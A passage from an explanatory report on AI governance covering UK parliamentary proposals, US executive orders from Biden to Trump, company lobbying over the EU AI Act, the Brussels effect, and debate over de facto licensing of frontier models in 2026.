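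The government tabled an amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with details left to later regulations and consultation. Smith's (2026) comment piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* gives a more dramatic account of a new clause tabled that week, saying it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The two accounts are compatible if investigating an incident requires such powers, but much will depend on the regulations.

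The MPs' committee wanted much more. Its report of 18 November identifies ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model, require incident reports or halt a release. It proposes a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a frontier AI law on 6 December. He told the BBC that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models, and he also opposed legally requiring independent tests before release (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law. Officials had a narrower fear, that a new regulator could lead the AI Security Institute to lose its early access to American models.

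That fear comes directly from the arrangement made at Bletchley, because companies give the institute access voluntarily and can also withdraw it. It is less clear that they would pull their products from Britain. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still sell models in the EU, where they face binding duties and fines, though the EU is a much larger market, so they have more reason to accept its rules. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, maintains that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

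Burnham wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to begin work on a "new global code" in 2027. The committee is asking for an international convention on AI safety and security, which would be firmer than a code.

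## How US policymakers and companies reacted to foreign rules

In the week of the Bletchley summit, the Biden administration presented its own AI policy as an example for other countries. President Biden signed an executive order on 30 October 2023, and Vice President Harris promoted it in London two days later.

### Biden's order and Harris's speech

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and much of this order's safety section assigns them work (Federal Register, 2023). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write voluntary guidelines for developing and testing AI models. These included guidelines for *red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

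But the order did require developers of the largest models to report to the government on their training plans, their protection of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and the results of red-team tests. It imposed this requirement under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

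Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. A cluster running at that theoretical maximum would take about 11.6 days to reach the general threshold for models.

That threshold was ten times the AI Act's. A model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, like the 400-billion-parameter example above, falls in the EU's upper tier, but its developer would not have had to report it to the US government. Developers above the US threshold only had to report. They didn't have to achieve any particular test result, and the reporting rules gave no agency the power to stop a release. Under the AI Act, developers in the upper tier must assess and reduce risks, and can be fined if they don't.

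The order was also much easier to undo than the AI Act. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, according to a note in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The EU needed votes in both the Parliament and the Council just to postpone some of the Act's deadlines.

Harris (2023), in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons might threaten humanity's existence. She suggested that it is also "existential" for an elderly man to lose his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, or for a young father to go to prison because of biased facial recognition. She wanted the term "AI safety" to cover both kinds of harm.

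Harris also announced a US AI Safety Institute to write standards for testing models. Bloomberg's *Kamala Harris Will Lay Out AI Strategy in London Speech* (2023) places it inside the Commerce Department. She called the voluntary commitments the White House had obtained from leading AI companies "an initial step", arguing that some technology companies put profit first when governments don't regulate them. She wanted Congress to pass a law.

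Harris said American policies were meant to "serve as a model for global policy", an ambitious goal for a country without a general AI law when the EU was weeks away from agreeing one. If companies design their products around the first comprehensive law in a large market, later lawmakers have less influence, which is a reason for Congress to act before Europe's rules become the default. Harris instead argued for speed because of the pace of the technology. Congress did not act quickly, and in 2024 Robertson was still describing Washington as "fumbling" through possible rules.

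### What American companies said and what they asked for

On Wednesday 24 May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman made the best-known threat to leave Europe. He told Reuters that the draft AI Act would be "overregulating", but that he had heard lawmakers would pull it back. The Financial Times quoted him as saying that OpenAI would try to comply but would "cease operations" in Europe if it couldn't. By Friday he had tweeted that the company had "no plans to leave", according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023).

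Before Altman retracted his threat, the EU's internal market commissioner, Thierry Breton, replied that the rules "cannot be bargained". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, took a milder line than Altman and expected an acceptable compromise. Altman's threat was conditional from the start, and he retracted it within two days, which suggests that leaving such a large market was never attractive.

Altman wasn't against all regulation. On the day of the threat, he told an audience in Munich that regulators should usually wait and see, but that AI was an area "where we should be proactive". The following month, *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reported, based on documents, that OpenAI had been trying to weaken the AI Act while publicly calling for stronger guardrails.

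Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts* compares OpenAI's arguments with those of Microsoft and Google, which wanted strict duties only for companies that apply AI to high-risk uses. It describes the lobbying as successful because the Parliament's draft did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. But lawmakers already had their own good reasons to avoid that classification. According to the article, OpenAI also encouraged lawmakers to make foundation models a separate category, which gave their developers separate duties. OpenAI seems to have wanted rules that were written for its kind of product and lighter than those the draft might have imposed.

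American trade associations complained about the AI Act's burden after the December 2023 deal, but they were speaking for many members at once, so their complaints don't show that any one member would withhold a product or refuse to comply. Companies later disagreed about the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Meta refused to sign it in July 2025. In a policy paper, OpenAI (2026) boasts that it was the first US-based developer to sign, but it also asks the EU for simpler rules and warns that "Europe must not stand in its own way".

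### The Brussels effect

American companies and officials care about European law partly because it can change what companies do elsewhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the *Brussels effect* in 2012. It works through the market, without a treaty or any pressure on foreign governments:

1. The EU sets a strict rule for everyone who sells in its market.
2. Foreign companies comply, because the market is too valuable to leave.
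3. A company compares the cost of running a separate European version with the cost of applying the European rule everywhere.
4. If the separate version costs more, the company follows the rule worldwide.
5. Other governments may then copy the rule, which their largest companies already follow.

Mok's *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* gives the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, as the main example of the Brussels effect. Many multinational companies extended their GDPR compliance beyond Europe, and many governments passed similar laws.

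With AI, the third step works differently for models than for the products built on them. Training a second frontier model just for Europe would be extremely expensive, so a developer that changes how it trains a model to satisfy EU law will probably change it for everyone. A safety evaluation done for the AI Office also covers the model Americans use. But a company can cheaply switch off a product feature just for users in Europe.

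The well-known cases of regional splitting are the kind that costs companies little. In June 2024, Apple said it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features from EU customers, and it released them there the following spring. In July, Meta said it would not offer its upcoming Llama models that handle both images and text in the EU. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and Meta's dispute with European regulators was chiefly about using personal data for training, so neither company was mainly reacting to the AI Act.

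It is harder to find a company that changed its conduct worldwide because of the AI Act. OpenAI's signature on the code is evidence that it accepted European duties, but not that those duties changed its behavior elsewhere. Sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks before the Act was in force, so a framework published since then can't simply be credited to the Act.

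American lawmakers have not copied the EU's threshold. De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and the proposed Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 both used Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations.

Mok, writing in 2025, concluded that the effect was weaker for AI than it had been for online shopping and social media. The United States and China were competing through subsidies and export controls, and the EU finds it harder to match these than to pass a law. Many countries wanted their own models, trained in their own languages, and some European governments and companies had begun to complain that the AI Act was too burdensome. Mok still thought the European market was as attractive as before, and wanted the EU to work on global standards instead of waiting for companies to spread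 its rules.

That conclusion is plausible, but Mok's essay, published by the European Liberal Forum, is a policy argument and does not measure what companies did. It also came out before the Commission could enforce the rules for models. A much better test would come if the AI Office ordered a developer to make a model safer, because the developer would then have to decide whether to give everyone the safer version.

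### Vance in Paris and the AI Action Plan

Trump revoked Biden's order and replaced it within days. His new order, dated 23 January 2025, required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's and to write an action plan (Federal Register, 2025).

On 11 February, Vice President JD Vance presented the new policy at the summit in Paris. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off and would protect established companies from newcomers. He said the administration was troubled by reports that foreign governments were considering "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, which "America cannot and will not accept".

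Vance's complaints about existing European law were more about the internet than AI. He objected to the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle illegal and harmful content, and said that the GDPR burdened smaller firms with endless compliance costs. He added that some had blocked European users. The National's *JD Vance tells AI summit Europe made a mistake* (2025) connects that remark to the Digital Services Act, but in the transcript it follows his criticism of the GDPR. He named no companies, and the remark doesn't show that any had withdrawn an AI model because of the AI Act.

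The speech's strongest argument is the one about newcomers, since a large company can spread legal costs over more sales. It applies less well to the AI Act's upper tier, because anyone who can afford to train a model at that scale can probably afford lawyers too.

*Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, praised Vance's speech as a "full-throated rejection" of European-style regulation. After the speech, the United States declined to sign the summit's statement.

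The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. As Mok describes it, the 28-page plan's main aim was to win the competition with China, partly by exporting American chips, models and applications as a package to countries willing to join an American alliance. In the plan, the White House accused international bodies of promoting burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and of being open to Chinese influence. The export policy gives Washington another reason to oppose foreign AI laws, since strict rules in a country make the package harder to sell there.

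### The June 2026 order and the argument about licensing

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. Trump responded on 2 June with an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that still condemned "overly burdensome regulation" but gave the government a role in releasing the most capable models.

Under the order, agencies develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps choose. The public release may come later. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days of government access, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes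 Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

The order states that this section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Commentators disagreed about how much it changed. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* treats it as a sign that accelerationists still dominated the administration. A critic in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* called it a win for officials concerned with safety and the groundwork for a licensing regime.

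Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic had to withdraw them from public use for 19 days. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to limit the release. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a full launch.

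Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, criticizes the administration in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that no single step amounts to licensing and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But he argues that after seeing what happened to Anthropic, a company has good reason to treat a request as an order, and the government then decides who gets a model and when. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of licensing, because the government acted after release and without an agreed threshold for danger.

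Just Security counters that the order creates no licensing scheme, that it could not lawfully create one without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. The argument is persuasive about the order, but the denial of a licensing scheme covers only one section of it, and the action against Anthropic used export-control law. Courts also have little to review when a company agrees to a request, as OpenAI did.

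"De facto licensing" therefore seems a fair description of what happened in June and July, though two companies' experience is limited evidence that the system is permanent. This arrangement is stricter than the AI Act in one respect, because the Act doesn't make developers wait for permission before releasing a general-purpose model. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some in the industry, after betting heavily on Trump's hands-off approach, longed for Biden-style regulation.

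The withdrawal of Mythos and Fable is a clearer example of one government changing what AI users everywhere could buy than anything the AI Act has produced so far. The change came from the US government's control over American companies, not from market size.

Officials finished the voluntary framework around the start of August and kept it secret. Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, is suing for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). De Mooy accepts that governments may reasonably review dangerous models before release, but wants published criteria, a fixed time limit, reasons for each decision and a right of appeal. The government could keep its tests classified and still publish the threshold for review, as it has long done with export controls on encryption.

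*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists several unresolved points, including whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. Britain's AI Security Institute depends on such sharing.
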